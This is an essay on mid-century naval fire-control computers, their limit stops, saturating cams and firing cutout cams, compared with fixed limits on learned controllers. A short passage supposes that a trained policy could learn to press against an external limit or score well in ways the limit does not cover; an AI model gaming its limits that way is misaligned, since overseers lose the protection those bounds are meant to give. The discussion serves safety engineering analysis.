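# Fire-control computers and fixed safety limits on learned controllers

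## How guns were aimed by machine, and what it means to bound a controller

A fire-control computer calculates where a gun must point to hit a target, given the motion of the target and of the firing ship. For much of the twentieth century, navies used mechanical ones built from shafts, gears and cams. The computers and the guns they aimed also had fixed limits that worked the same way whoever was giving the orders. Metal stops ended the travel of a shaft or a gun mount, and cutout devices broke the firing circuit when a gun pointed at its own ship.

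Engineers now face a related problem with controllers that are trained rather than written by hand. Such a program may run a cooling plant, fly an aircraft or operate a computer, and its designers often cannot predict what it will do in every situation. One response is to put a hard-coded limit between the program and the machinery. Can such a limit bound what the program does without relying on the program's own reasoning? Comparison with the older machinery helps make that question precise. The two are similar in engineering structure, but this does not mean that the designers of modern safety devices borrowed anything from naval gunnery.

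### The fire-control problem

Hitting something close and stationary takes little calculation. Before 1800, naval gunners fought at "pistol shot", about 50 yards, and levelled their guns by eye, according to *Introduction to Fire Control*, a chapter of the U.S. Naval Academy textbook *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery* (1957). As ranges grew, shells spent longer in the air, so gravity, wind and the movement of both ships affected the shot more.

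The largest corrections are for relative motion. Two delays separate the sighting from the hit: the time it takes to work out the aim and send it to the gun, and the shell's time in flight. An aircraft flying at 300 knots covers about 170 yards a second. If it is crossing in front of the gun and the shell takes ten seconds to arrive, the gun has to point nearly a mile ahead of it.

The method for dealing with this is simple in outline. Measure the present range R, work out the rate r at which the range is changing, and assume that the rate holds steady. After a time t the range will be

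*R + r × t*

and the same sum serves for bearing and, against aircraft, for elevation. A machine with a clock inside it can keep the calculation going continuously. The Navy's simplest mechanical rangekeeper, the "Baby Ford", did little more than that. There is a circularity, though. The right t includes the shell's time of flight, which depends on where the target will be, which depends on t. The Navy's later antiaircraft computer closed in on the answer by successive approximations. None of this arithmetic helps if the pilot turns after the gun has fired.

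The gun also tilts as the ship rolls and pitches, which changes both its train (its horizontal angle measured from the bow) and its elevation (its angle above the deck). To time their shots, gunners once hung a round shot from a spar and lit the charge just before the swinging weight came parallel with the mast. Proper correction became possible only in the First World War, with the gyroscope, whose spinning axis keeps its direction while the ship moves around it. This provides a true vertical from which to measure the tilt of the deck.

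### From director to gun

The US Navy's Mark 37 system, in service from the Second World War into the early Cold War, shows how the parts worked together. It mainly controlled 5-inch guns, against aircraft and ships. Destroyers carried one complete system and battleships four. *Linear-Rate Antiaircraft Fire Control Systems*, another chapter in the textbook, traces the signal through the Mark 37.

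The signal starts in the director, an enclosed sighting station high in the ship. Six or seven men inside keep telescopes, a rangefinder and a radar on the target. The whole station turns to follow the target, so its angle gives the target's bearing. Synchros, which are paired devices much like small electric motors, carry the measurements down to a protected plotting room. Turning the shaft of one makes the distant shaft of the other turn through the same angle. In the plotting room, a gyroscope unit called the stable element measures the tilt of the deck. The compass and speed log supply the ship's own course and speed, and operators set in the wind by hand.

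The computer, a Mark 1 or the later Mark 1A, turns all this into a gun order: the train and elevation angles that it sends to the gun. In outline,

*gun train order = director train + deflection*

*gun elevation order = director elevation + sight angle − tilt correction*

Deflection and sight angle are the sideways and vertical offsets that allow for target motion, gravity, wind and other factors (deflection also includes its own tilt correction). The computer also sends a setting for the shell's time fuze, and it sends signals back to the director that turn the sights to follow the target's predicted motion. If the prediction is good, the men in the director have nothing to correct.

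The order reaches the gun as an electrical signal. *Automatic Control Equipment*, from the textbook's first volume, describes the loop that turns this signal into movement. The equipment compares the ordered angle with the mount's actual angle, amplifies the difference and uses it to control a power drive, which turns the mount until the difference is zero. The chapter gives a top speed of 25 degrees per second in train for a twin 5-inch mount under automatic control. The *OP1064 Appendix*, part of the Navy's own manual, *Computer Mark 1 and Modifications* (1945), gives limits of 30 degrees per second in train and 15 in elevation, and the mounts fall behind any order that changes faster. The gun can therefore point away from the ordered position even when nothing is broken.

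*Gun Fire Control System Mark 37* (1949), the operating instructions from the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, lists gun train order, gun elevation order and gun firing as three separate circuits. The orders keep the gun aimed all the time, but it normally fires only when somebody closes a firing key in the director or the plotting room, or presses a foot treadle at the mount. The gun also has interlocks, devices that block an action unless stated conditions hold. On the 5-inch gun described in *Semiautomatic Weapons*, another first-volume chapter, the firing pin does not touch the primer that ignites the charge until the breech has closed completely, so pressing the key with the breech open has no effect.

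### Three kinds of limit

This machinery had limits at several points, and it is easy to run them together.

Some limits restricted the quantities that the computer could take in or handle accurately. Stops in the shafting of the stable element prevented it from passing on a tilt of more than 22½ degrees. The stops protected the equipment but did not improve the shooting. If the ship rolled further, the computer worked from a tilt smaller than the true one. The computer had its own limits, and its accuracy fell sharply for targets above 70 degrees of elevation.

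Other limits restricted where the machinery could move. A limit stop is a part that halts a shaft or a gun mount at the end of its permitted travel. According to *Elements of Guns and Mounts*, mounts built to fire at both ships and aircraft could point from 10 or 15 degrees below the horizontal to about 85 degrees above it.

Other limits controlled when the gun could fire. A firing cutout, a cam-driven device in the mount, broke the firing circuit whenever the gun pointed into a forbidden zone, such as the ship's own bridge. *Battery Alignment*, the textbook's chapter on lining up a ship's guns and sights, warns against confusing cutouts with stops, because cutouts leave the gun free to move. A gun following an aircraft could swing across the superstructure, stop firing while it pointed there, and fire again on the far side.

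The computer calculated the aim, and a device at the gun enforced the rule against hitting one's own ship. Naval Ordnance and Gunnery lists the computer's inputs, and none describes the ship's masts, funnels or other guns. If a target lay on the far side of the bridge, the computer would presumably have sent an order to aim straight through the bridge. Enforcing the rule at the gun had a practical advantage because the crew could switch a mount out of automatic control and aim it with handwheels. This bypassed the computer and would have bypassed any rule inside it, but the cutout cam on the 5-inch mount turned with the mount itself, so the rule still applied.

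The rotation stops on the Mark 37 director protected its cables, but someone who heard only that the system had hard limits on rotation might easily suppose they kept the guns from pointing at the ship. *The Mark 37 Director* (1958) gives the limit as 375 degrees in either direction from the stowed position, because the cables running up into the director could stand only so much twist. The stops limited accumulated rotation, but the director could still face any bearing because it could make more than a full turn each way. A director that had already turned 370 degrees to the right could follow a target only 5 degrees further that way, while one that had turned 10 degrees to the right would face the same bearing with 365 degrees left. A small dial showed the trainer, the man who turned the director, how much twist he had left. In elevation, mechanical stops held the line of sight between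 25 degrees below and 110 degrees above.

### Learned policies and fixed limits

A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that is produced by training rather than written by hand. It is often a neural network, a large set of numbers that a training procedure adjusts repeatedly so that the resulting actions score better on some measure. The policy may work very well and still be hard to inspect, since engineers cannot read from the numbers what it will do in a situation unlike any in its training. A fixed limit is a hard-coded or mechanical restriction outside the controller, which training does not change. Engineers can check it without understanding the policy. For example, a valve that cannot open past 60 percent stays within that limit even if the policy's output is 80.

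The comparison with guns is loose here because these guns had no learned component. Designers worked out the computer's formulas beforehand and built them into its mechanism, and the human crew did the adapting. The control officer estimated the target's heading, speed and rate of climb and telephoned the figures to the plotting room. The men at the sights turned their handwheels when the target drifted out of view, and observers watched where the shells burst and called corrections.

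The crew did have some mechanical help. In its automatic mode the computer compared the target motion it had predicted with the motion that the director observed, and used the difference to correct its figures for heading, speed and climb. Naval Ordnance and Gunnery describes the speed of this correction by a time constant, the number of seconds in which an error shrinks to 37 percent of its size. With a constant of two seconds, an error of 100 yards per second falls to 37 after two seconds and to about 14 after four. In symbols, an error that starts at e₀ has shrunk after t seconds to

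*e₀ × exp(−t / T)*

where T is the time constant. This is adaptation of a kind, but it adjusts three numbers inside a formula that stays as the designers left it. Training a policy produces the formula itself.

Lessons from gunnery should also be applied to learned controllers with caution because adding a stop did not change anything in a gunnery computer. A policy trained with a limit in place can, in principle, learn to operate right up against it, or to score well in a way the limit does not cover. There is no direct evidence from guns on how much that matters.

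### Outputs, states and outcomes

A limit usually guarantees something narrower than safety, although people often say that it makes a system safe. A car illustrates the difference.

An output bound is a guarantee about the commands that reach the machinery. For example, a block under a car's accelerator pedal can prevent the driver from asking for more than half throttle, but the car can still gather speed down a long hill. A state bound is a guarantee about the physical or digital condition that the commands lead to. A speed governor comes much closer to giving one than the block does, because it measures the speed and cuts the fuel at the cap, though on a steep enough hill it would also need to work the brakes. An outcome bound is a guarantee that a stated harm, such as a collision, does not occur. The governor does not give this guarantee, since a car limited to 60 miles an hour can still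 hit a wall at that speed.

Each step from command to condition to harm depends on more facts about the world. A car's speed depends on hills and the car's weight as well as the throttle, and whether that speed leads to a collision depends on other drivers, the road surface and whether people are paying attention. A guarantee that holds at one level can fail at the next even when every part works as its designer intended.

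The gun's limits roughly fit the same scheme. The stops in the stable element bounded an output, the tilt angle sent to the computer. The elevation stops on a mount bounded a state, the barrel's actual angle, regardless of the angle ordered or how far the drive lagged behind it. The firing cutout fits less neatly because it bounded an output, the firing signal, according to a state, the direction of the gun. It was meant to secure an outcome, that no shell would strike the ship that fired it, but it could do so only if the cam matched the ship's actual structure and the linkage worked when needed.

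We therefore don't learn much from hearing that a controller, mechanical or learned, operates "within hard limits" unless we also know what the limits bound and under what conditions they hold.

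## The Mark 1 gunnery computer: what its cams and stops limited

Most limits in the Mark 1 computer came from the shapes of the parts that did the arithmetic, and metal stops supplied the rest. These limits kept each quantity within a fixed range but did not ensure that it was correct. In a few situations, a quantity could be badly wrong even though every part worked as designed.

### Arithmetic in metal

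The Mark 1 was an analog computer, so it represented numbers by physical amounts, in this case the rotation of shafts, instead of digits. In an example from Naval Ordnance and Gunnery's *Surface Fire Control Problem*, one turn of a range shaft stands for 100 yards, so 52 turns from zero would stand for 5,200 yards.

Gears multiply by a constant. The computer received speeds in knots but calculated in yards per second, and one knot is 0.563 yards per second. Gears in the ratio 22 to 39 give 0.564, which is close enough.

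A differential adds two rotations. Two gears face each other, and smaller gears mesh between them on a cross-shaft that is free to swing round. If only one facing gear turns, the small gears roll around the other and carry the cross-shaft with them. If both turn, the cross-shaft turns by half their sum, and a 2:1 gear restores the full sum. Reversing one input gives subtraction.

Some quantities do not vary in proportion to others, so a fixed gear ratio cannot compute them. A 5-inch shell, for example, drifts sideways by 10 yards at a range of 5,000 yards but by 69 yards at 10,000. For these quantities the designer cuts a cam, a metal plate whose edge (or a groove in its face) lies at a different distance from the centre for each angle of rotation. The range shaft turns the plate, and a follower resting against it moves in or out by the right amount. The cam works like a table of answers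 that covers only the inputs it was cut for.

A multiplier relies on similar triangles. One input tilts a pivoted arm by moving its far end a distance *a*, and the other moves a pin a distance *b* along the arm's baseline. The pin rises by

*x = a × b / K*

where K is a fixed length in the mechanism. A component solver splits a speed into a part along the line of sight and a part across it. It places a pin at a distance from the centre of a disk that represents the speed, and at an angle that represents the bearing. Two slides then read off how far the pin lies from each of two perpendicular lines. For a ship making 20 knots with the target 30 degrees off the bow, the slides give 17.3 knots along the line of sight and 10 across it.

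The disk integrator adds up change over time. A motor turns a flat disk at constant speed, and a pair of balls carries the motion from the disk to a roller. When the balls are at the centre of the disk, the roller does not turn. The further out they are, the faster the disk's surface moves under them and the faster the roller turns. If the range rate sets the balls' distance from the centre, the roller's total rotation gives the change in range since the motor started, even if the rate has varied.

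The designers chained three of these integrators to keep track of an aircraft's bearing. The quantity they needed was

*bearing rate = crossing speed × sec E / R*

where crossing speed is the sideways part of the relative motion, R is the range and E is the target's angle above the horizontal. The secant, sec E, is 1 divided by the cosine of E. It comes in because bearing is an angle around the horizon. What counts is the distance to the point directly below the aircraft, R × cos E, and for an aircraft nearly overhead that distance is very short.

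One cam supplied 1/R to the first integrator, whose roller drove the disk of the second. Another cam supplied sec E to the second integrator, whose roller drove the disk of the third. The crossing speed set the position of the balls in the third integrator, and its roller turned by the change in bearing. An error in either cam therefore directly affected the bearing.

### Limit stops and intermittent drives

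All these parts have limited travel. A follower can reach the end of its groove and a rack can run off its gear, and a motor that keeps driving after that can damage the mechanism.

A limit stop prevents this by halting the shaft. Part of the shaft is threaded and carries a nut, which a guide keeps from turning. As the shaft rotates, the nut travels along the thread until it hits a stop at one end, and the shaft can turn no further. The travelling nut allows the many turns a shaft might need to cover its range of values, whereas a plain peg would catch the shaft within a single turn.

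The maintenance volume of *Computer Mark 1* describes a test of one of these stops, on the line that carried the apparent wind. The technician sets the ship's speed to 40 knots, straight into a 60-knot wind, which should bring the line to its limit of 100 knots. He then raises the ship's speed until the motor stops driving, repeats the test at the other end of the travel, and checks that the motor stops at the same speed. Before adjusting anything, he has to switch off the power and turn the gears by hand from one limit to the other to check that no other part jams before the nut reaches the stop, since the stop can't protect a part that does.

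The unit checks in *Computer Mark 1* cover the ranges of other lines: 0 to 400 knots for target speed, 250 knots downward to 150 upward for rate of climb, and up to 450 knots in either direction for range rate.

The 250-knot limit on descent could matter in battle. An aircraft diving straight at the ship at 350 knots from 60 degrees above the horizon loses height at 303 knots and closes horizontally at 175 knots. From those two figures, the component solvers would correctly give a range closing at 350 knots and a constant elevation. With the descent rate held at 250 knots, they would give a range closing at about 304 knots and a target rising across the line of sight at about 27 knots. Those values are ordinary for a slower aircraft on a path that will carry it over the ship, and guns aimed at that aircraft would shoot high.

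The crew could work around this. When they saw a steep dive, someone in the director estimated the diving speed and telephoned it to the plotting room. The computer operator set the target's horizontal speed and rate of climb to zero and shifted a handcrank from automatic to hand. This cut off the motor that normally drove the range-rate shaft. The operator then cranked the estimated speed directly onto the shaft.

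An intermittent drive transmits rotation over part of the input's travel, then disconnects the output while the input keeps turning. This suits a line that feeds several mechanisms, one of which has a smaller range of travel than the others. A limit stop would restrict the whole line to that smaller range, whereas an intermittent drive stops only the restricted mechanism and lets the others keep running.

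According to the maintenance volume, the drive on the deflection line should cut out, stopping its output gear, when the counter reads 320 or 680 mils. The counter reads 500 at zero deflection and each mil is 3.4 minutes of arc, so the limits are about 10 degrees either way. The checks run deflection itself out to 100 and 900 mils, about 23 degrees either way. The drive seems to have sat just ahead of the transmitters that sent deflection to the gun sights, which were a secondary means of aiming. If so, a deflection of 15 degrees would have gone into the gun order in full, while the sight setting stayed at 10 degrees.

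Computers from serial number 390 onward had an intermittent drive on the line to the secant cam as well, and the Navy did not alter the earlier ones. The later computers could accept targets down to 25 degrees below the horizontal. The drive presumably let the elevation shaft travel further than the cam could.

Engineers call a quantity saturated when it stays at its limit however far the true value goes beyond it. Both devices saturate a quantity to protect the mechanism.

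### Errors the designers accepted

The shapes of the cams also imposed limits, which the designers chose deliberately. According to the appendix to the Navy's manual, *Computer Mark 1*, a machine that was equally accurate for every combination of inputs would have been several times as large. The designers used approximate solutions to keep the size down, and the manual calls the resulting inaccuracies Class B errors.

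Designers could make a part smaller without losing much accuracy. The angle by which a gun must point above the line of sight rises with range along a curve, and a cam that supplied the whole angle would have to be large. But the curve stays fairly close to a straight line, so a gear can supply the line, a much smaller cam can supply the difference between the line and the curve, and a differential can add the two.

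Other simplifications did reduce accuracy. When the crew or the automatic equipment corrected the estimates of target motion, the computer had to convert an angle into a speed. An exact conversion would have needed another secant device, another cam for 1/R and several more mechanisms. The designers instead used fixed gear ratios, which gave a roughly right correction, and repeated corrections converged on the answer.

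The designers had good reasons not to seek high accuracy everywhere. The shell's initial velocity, for example, was an estimate that was probably off by 10 percent, so there was no point in adding mechanisms to handle it to within 1 percent. The designers also tried to confine large errors to input values that seldom occurred. Most errors were small enough to ignore within the usual range of values, but as a result a few became very large outside it.

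### Above 70 degrees

The secant is 1 at the horizon and only 2 at 60 degrees, but then it climbs steeply, to 2.9 at 70 degrees, 5.8 at 80 and 11.5 at 85. A cam follower that moves 1.9 units between 0 and 70 degrees would have to move another 8.6 in the next 15. The designers judged this impractical and did not cut the secant cams above 70 degrees.

Take an aircraft at a range of 3,000 yards with a crossing speed of 200 knots. Naval Ordnance and Gunnery gives the rate at which a surface target's bearing changes, in minutes of arc per second, as 1,936 times the crossing speed in knots divided by the range in yards. For an aircraft the secant multiplies that figure. If the cam simply stayed at its 70-degree position, the results would be:

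| Target elevation | sec E | True bearing rate (degrees per second) | Rate with the cam held at 70 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 60° | 2.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 70° | 2.9 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 75° | 3.9 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| 80° | 5.8 | 12.4 | 6.3 |
| 85° | 11.5 | 24.7 | 6.3 |

The held rate is three-quarters of the true rate at 75 degrees, half at 80 and a quarter at 85. If the equipment kept correcting its estimates from observation, it would turn these false bearings into false values for the target's speed, heading and climb.

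The section that corrected for gun tilt used a separate secant device to convert deflection into the plane of the deck. This device was also accurate only up to 70 degrees, so the gun order could be wrong even when the tracking was right.

Corrections called by observers also fail to fix the aim above 70 degrees, according to the appendix, because the errors grow too fast. A correction based on bursts fired at 75 degrees is almost useless if the target has reached 80 degrees by the time the correction takes effect.

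### Inside 1,500 yards

The 1/R cam had a similar problem at close range, where the reciprocal rises steeply. The integrators generated accurate changes of target position only between 1,500 and 22,500 yards. Below 1,500 yards, the follower moved onto a constant-radius part of the cam, so its output stayed at 1/1,500.

Bearing rate is crossing speed divided by range, leaving aside the secant for a target low in the sky. Inside 1,500 yards the computer was in effect dividing by 1,500 whatever the range, so

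*computed rate / true rate = R / 1,500*

At 1,000 yards the computed rate is two-thirds of the true one, and at 750 yards it is half. An aircraft crossing at 200 knots and 750 yards changes bearing at 8.6 degrees per second, but the computer would generate 4.3.

The problem got worse if the crew left rate control running, the Navy's name for correcting the target's speed, heading and climb from observation. The observed bearing was changing twice as fast as the one the computer generated. Because nothing could alter the flat cam, the two could agree only if the computer's value for the target's speed rose to a fictitious 400 knots.

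Once it did, the two errors would cancel in the tracking. The generated bearing would match the real one, the sights would stay on the aircraft, and the men in the director would see nothing to correct. But the prediction section used the same crossing speed to work out how far ahead to aim, and there the speed error would not be cancelled. A shell leaving the gun at 2,550 feet per second covers 750 yards in a little under a second, during which the aircraft moves about 100 yards. Working from 400 knots, an otherwise exact computer would aim about 200 yards ahead, and the shell would pass roughly 100 yards in front of the target.

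The doubling is exact only if the target accounts for all the crossing motion. The ship's own speed came from its log and could not be adjusted, so the target's speed figure had to make up the whole shortfall. If the ship's movement added 20 knots, the total crossing speed would be 220 knots and the computer would need 440, including 420 from the target. The maintenance checks ran target speed only up to 400 knots, so in this case the rates might never have agreed.

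Errors at the far end of the band were harmless. According to the appendix, operators should ignore those above 22,500 yards, and the arithmetic supports this. A ship with a crossing speed of 30 knots changes bearing by 2.6 minutes of arc per second at 22,500 yards and by 1.7 at 35,000, so even a cam stuck at its 22,500-yard value would be wrong by less than one minute of arc (a sixtieth of a degree) per second. Later versions of the computer could carry ranges up to 35,000 yards, but a shaft's ability to turn that far did not guarantee accurate answers there.

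### A rolling deck and a slow mount

The third of the larger errors concerned the trunnions, the pivots on which a gun elevates. When the deck tilts sideways to the line of fire the trunnions tilt with it, and a raised barrel swings off to one side. The mount has to turn to bring it back. For a given sideways tilt, which the Navy called cross-level, the geometry gives roughly

*tan(correction in train) = tan(gun elevation) × sin(cross-level)*

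With the gun at 80 degrees and a cross-level of 15 degrees, the correction is 56 degrees, which matches the figure in the appendix. During each full roll of the ship, the mount must swing 56 degrees one way, return, and do the same on the other side, for a total of 224 degrees in a destroyer's nine-second roll.

The required train rate averages 25 degrees per second, within the 5-inch mount's limit of 30, but it peaks at about 60 as the deck passes through level. At that point a 15-degree roll is tilting the ship at about 10.5 degrees per second, and each degree of tilt requires 5.7 degrees of train. The barrel would then fall further behind its order, even if the order was accurate.

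This was part of the reason for stopping at 70 degrees. The appendix describes accurate tilt corrections above that elevation as largely wasted. The same calculation at 70 degrees gives a peak of about 29 degrees per second, just within what the mount could manage.

The designers stopped at 15 degrees of tilt for a similar reason. Beyond that, holding the guns steady would often have needed faster drives. When the tilt reached 20 degrees both along the line of sight and across it, the computer's corrections could be wrong by several degrees, even if the stable element supplied the right tilt. A gun pointing 3 degrees to the side of a low target 5,000 yards away misses by about 260 yards.

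### Knowing when not to trust the gun order

Saturation kept these quantities within their limits, so the computer could not register a descent of 300 knots or a secant of 11. But a saturated output is easily mistaken for a correct one. For the aircraft in the table, a bearing rate of 6.3 degrees per second is correct at 70 degrees but only half the true rate at 80, and nobody could tell from the number alone which case applied. The same can happen when software clips a learned controller's settings to a permitted range.

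The appendix describes no alarm for any of these conditions, so the crew had to recognize when the errors were large enough to matter and judge whether the gun orders were reliable enough to justify firing. The accuracy limits did not stop the guns from firing. If the crew had to fire at a target above 70 degrees, the appendix advises firing at the midpoint of the roll, when the deck is nearly level and the tilt errors are smallest. Inside 1,500 yards, the advice was to stop rate control so that the false bearing rate did not corrupt the target's speed. Designers of later electronic computers could address the problem more directly with overload indication circuits, which U.S. Army Materiel Command's *Fire Control Computing Systems* (1970) includes among the equipment of a complete analog computer.

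Relying on the crew was reasonable when the unusual values were rare, but some of them were most likely to occur during an attack. A ship's roll could reach 20 degrees as it turned sharply to evade the enemy, and an attacking aircraft might well come within 1,500 yards or pass nearly overhead. The crew would then have had to remember the exceptions when they were busiest.

The Navy supplied fifteen standard problems, the A tests, for routine checks that the computer was in order. According to the appendix, these tests checked the mechanism but did not represent real operating problems, and they revealed neither the largest Class B errors nor the average ones. A computer could pass all fifteen and still send gun orders that were several degrees wrong when its ship was turning hard.

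## The firing cutout cam: a fixed rule about where a gun may fire

A gun order that was several degrees wrong usually just wasted ammunition, but it could do more harm if the gun was pointing close to the ship's own bridge or funnel when it fired. The firing cutout guarded against that. Of all the limits on these guns, it comes closest to a fixed limit on a learned controller's output.

### Blocking fire instead of movement

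Before the cutout, mounts had stops that kept the gun from pointing at its own ship. Arthur Halsey's patent *Gun firing mechanism* (1927) describes how these stops hampered antiaircraft crews. If an aircraft zigzagged in from astern, or the ship was rolling and pitching heavily, the gun could hit a stop and the crew could no longer keep it on the target. Halsey wanted the gun to follow the aircraft the whole time, so that it could fire as soon as its line of fire was clear.

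His mechanism let the gun point anywhere the mount could reach but disconnected the trigger in the dangerous directions. It opened an electrical switch and, at the same time, separated a coupling between the foot pedal and the firing latch.

The change reduced protection. A gun that cannot point at the bridge cannot hit it, even if a round goes off by itself in an overheated barrel. A cutout only blocks the firing signal, so it cannot stop such a round.

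### A map cut in metal

The cutout depends on two angles, train and elevation, which a cam can combine. *Basic Mechanisms*, a chapter of a later Navy training manual, explains that each position on the cam plate corresponds to one combination of train and elevation. The plate is low where firing is safe and raised where it is forbidden.

Naval Ordnance and Gunnery describes the version on the 5-inch/54 mount (5-inch bore, barrel 54 times as long). The circular plate makes one turn for each full turn in train. A plunger rests on its face and moves along a radius as the elevation changes, from near the centre at maximum elevation to the outer edge at minimum, so each point on the plate corresponds to one direction in which the gun can point. When the plunger rides up onto a raised area, it pushes a lever that breaks the firing circuit.

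Other mounts used a drum with the map on its curved surface. The drum turned as the gun trained, and the follower slid along the drum as the gun elevated.

The plunger cannot climb a vertical wall, so the edge of the raised area slopes at 30 degrees to the face of the plate. This lets the plunger ride up without much wear. The circuit breaks when the plunger is two-thirds of the way up the slope, so whoever lays out the cam must scribe three lines: the boundary of the danger zone, the foot of the slope and the top of the slope.

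Some illustrative dimensions show why. If the raised area stands 1/8 inch above the low one, the slope is

*0.125 / tan 30° = 0.22 inches*

wide, and the circuit breaks 0.14 inches from the foot. Suppose the machinist mistakes the boundary line for the foot of the slope. At a point 4 inches from the centre of the plate, 0.14 inches is about 2 degrees of train. The gun would go on firing for 2 degrees after it had entered the forbidden zone.

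### The same rule for every order

The cutout is one of several interlocks in a naval gun's firing circuit. *Firing Equipment (General)*, another Navy training chapter, describes one that checks that the loading equipment is clear of the recoiling parts. Firing voltage passes only when every interlock's condition is met.

A patent filed in 1946, *Gun firing mechanism with cutout device*, shows how the cutout fits into a mount that can fire in more than one way. Pressing the foot pedal about 7 degrees closes an electrical switch, and the gun fires if the switch at the remote director is also closed. Pressing the pedal past 10 degrees engages a mechanical linkage, which can fire the gun if the electrical system has failed. The cutout has a switch in series with the other two, and it also unlatches the linkage. If C stands for "the cutout permits fire", then in outline

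*gun fires = C and [(pedal partly down and director switch closed) or pedal fully down]*

Because C stands outside the bracket, no combination of actions at the pedal and the director can override it. The cam holds no information about the target, the computer's calculation or the person who pressed the switch, so when it opens the circuit, the gun cannot fire, whether the gun order is correct or mistaken and whether the gunner is calm or frightened.

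This also means the cutout cannot make exceptions. If an aircraft was about to crash into the ship from the direction of the funnel, the captain might well have accepted a few holes in the funnel to stop it, but the gun would still not have fired unless someone had disabled the mechanism.

For all this to work, the cam has to follow the gun itself. Naval Ordnance and Gunnery describes the 5-inch/54 cam as turned by "gun train order", which taken literally means the angle the computer sent, not the angle at which the gun pointed. In the 1946 patent, however, the drum is geared to the toothed ring on which the mount turns, and in Basic Mechanisms the plate turns with the train drive. If the gun lagged 5 degrees behind its order, a cam that followed the order would break the firing circuit 5 degrees early as the gun approached the bridge. It would also restore the circuit 5 degrees early on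 the far side, while the gun was still pointing at the bridge.

### Mapping the forbidden zone

The manufacturer built the rest of the mechanism into the mount but could not cut the cam, because its shape depended on the gun's position on the ship. Identical guns at opposite ends of a destroyer needed quite different cams, so the crew or the shipyard mapped the zone after each gun was aboard.

Their main instrument was a boresight, a telescope mounted in the barrel to sight along the axis of the bore. Naval Ordnance and Gunnery explains how to align the common type. The user fits a disc with a small hole at its centre into the muzzle, adjusts the telescope until its crosshairs fall on the hole, and then removes the disc. The gun is now pointing at whatever the crosshairs cover.

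For a 5-inch/38 gun, one method was to turn the mount to a series of train angles and find the lowest safe elevation at each. Someone marked these points on a printed sheet made for that exact model of gun. The resulting curve gives the rule in its simplest form:

*fire only if E > E_min(B)*

where E is the gun's elevation, B is its train, and E_min is the lowest safe elevation at that train angle. The shipyard then transferred the curve to a blank plate and machined it. The curve could not have corners sharper than a stated radius, presumably because the plunger could not have followed them.

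In a twin mount, the two barrels sit side by side, and the ship's structure obstructs them at slightly different angles, so each gun needed its own cam. One gun might stop firing as the mount swung towards an obstruction while the other continued for a few more degrees.

After installing the cam, the crew tested it with a voltmeter. They made sure that the gun was unloaded, pointed it in a safe direction, completed the firing circuit and connected the meter between the firing pin and ground. The meter was supposed to show the firing voltage. The crew needed this first reading because a broken wire also gives a reading of zero and could make a faulty cutout look sound. They then pointed the gun into the forbidden zone, where the reading was supposed to drop to zero. Finally, they moved the gun in and out of the zone at various points to check that the voltage disappeared at the correct angles.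 A voltage inside the zone suggested a bad switch, a faulty plug or poor insulation.

This procedure compares the cam with the plotted zone, so a cam could pass the test and still permit fire into a platform that a refit had added after the plotting. According to *System Alignment*, a chapter of a later training manual, the Navy had the cams plotted and cut only when all work on the masts, rigging and superstructure was complete, apparently in part to avoid this problem.

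### A deckhouse 50 feet away

For guns of 5 inches and above, the Bureau of Ordnance required a clearance of at least one caliber, the diameter of the bore, between the extended axis of the barrel and any fixed structure. For a 5-inch gun and an obstruction 50 feet (600 inches) away, the angle is

*arctan(5 / 600) = 0.48 degrees*

or about half a degree. The same 5 inches takes up more than a degree at 20 feet and only a quarter of a degree at 100 feet.

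Suppose a gun near the stern faces a deckhouse ahead of it and, for simplicity, every edge of the deckhouse is 50 feet away. Through the boresight, the deckhouse extends from 20 degrees left of the bow to 20 degrees right, and its roof is at 35 degrees of elevation. With the clearance added, the forbidden zone runs from 20.5 degrees left to 20.5 degrees right, at every elevation up to 35.5 degrees.

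| Train | Elevation | Where the gun points | Can it fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° right | 20° | At the deckhouse | No |
| 10° right | 50° | Over the roof | Yes |
| 20.3° right | 20° | Just past the corner, within the clearance | No |
| 25° right | 20° | Clear of the deckhouse | Yes |

A mount turning at 25 degrees per second crosses this 41-degree zone, and can fire again, in about 1.6 seconds.

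The 5-inch clearance is measured from the axis of the bore. The shell is also 5 inches wide, so its side passes only 2.5 inches from the deckhouse. At 50 feet, an error of a quarter of a degree in the cam is enough to close that gap.

### Allowing for delay

The 40-mm antiaircraft guns needed a much wider margin of 8 degrees because they did not stop firing as soon as the cutout worked. Naval Ordnance and Gunnery's *Automatic Weapons* suggests a likely reason. The 40-mm gun's trigger controlled only the rammer, which pushed each round into the barrel, and once ramming began the gun loaded and fired automatically. A cutout that released the trigger could not stop a round that was already being rammed.

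The size of the margin follows from the gun's movement during the delay. If the gun turns at a steady rate,

*margin needed = turning rate × delay*

For example, if a gun turns at 30 degrees per second, an 8-degree margin covers a delay of 8 / 30 = 0.27 seconds, or longer if the gun turns more slowly.

| Turning rate (degrees per second) | Delay covered by 8 degrees (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 |
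| 20 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 0.27 |
| 40 | 0.20 |

One transcription of the chapter in Naval Ordnance and Gunnery gives the clearance as 8 inches, and another gives it as 8 degrees. Degrees make better sense. The text calls the clearance "seemingly large" and explains it by the delay, but 8 inches is not much more than the 5 inches required for the bigger guns. At 50 feet, 8 inches is about three-quarters of a degree, which would allow for only 0.025 seconds of delay at 30 degrees per second.

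The margin reduced the area the gun could defend. An 8-degree margin on each side turns a mast 2 degrees wide into a blind arc of 18 degrees. The gun loses that arc even when it turns slowly and needs hardly any margin. Some later mounts seem to have handled this better. *System Alignment* mentions cams that supplied the cutout with the mount's position "plus lead", which presumably moved the cutoff point further ahead when the mount turned faster.

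Any fixed limit on a moving machine that takes time to respond has the same difficulty. The designer chooses a margin based on an assumed speed and delay, so the margin may be too small if the mechanism responds more slowly as it ages.

### What the rule left out

The Bureau of Ordnance wanted each gun to have the largest possible field of fire, so it limited what the cams could protect. The cams covered the ship's fixed structure. They covered crew members and movable equipment, such as cranes and other guns, only where these could not be moved out of the line of fire.

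The rule did not protect people inside the dangerous blast area around the muzzle, or boats, lockers, handrails and other gear that the crew could have moved but had not. The Bureau specifically disapproved of cutting cams to protect rigging and antennas. In peacetime, the crew had to plan target practice to avoid hitting them, and in wartime the crew had to accept the risk.

Under the regulations, designers also worked out the clearance for neighbouring guns and directors as if these were level and facing in their normal stowed directions. The barrel of a neighbouring gun that had swung round to fight might therefore be somewhere the cam allowed firing. For 20-mm guns, however, crews plotted the zone with the nearby ammunition lockers open, since they would probably be open in battle.

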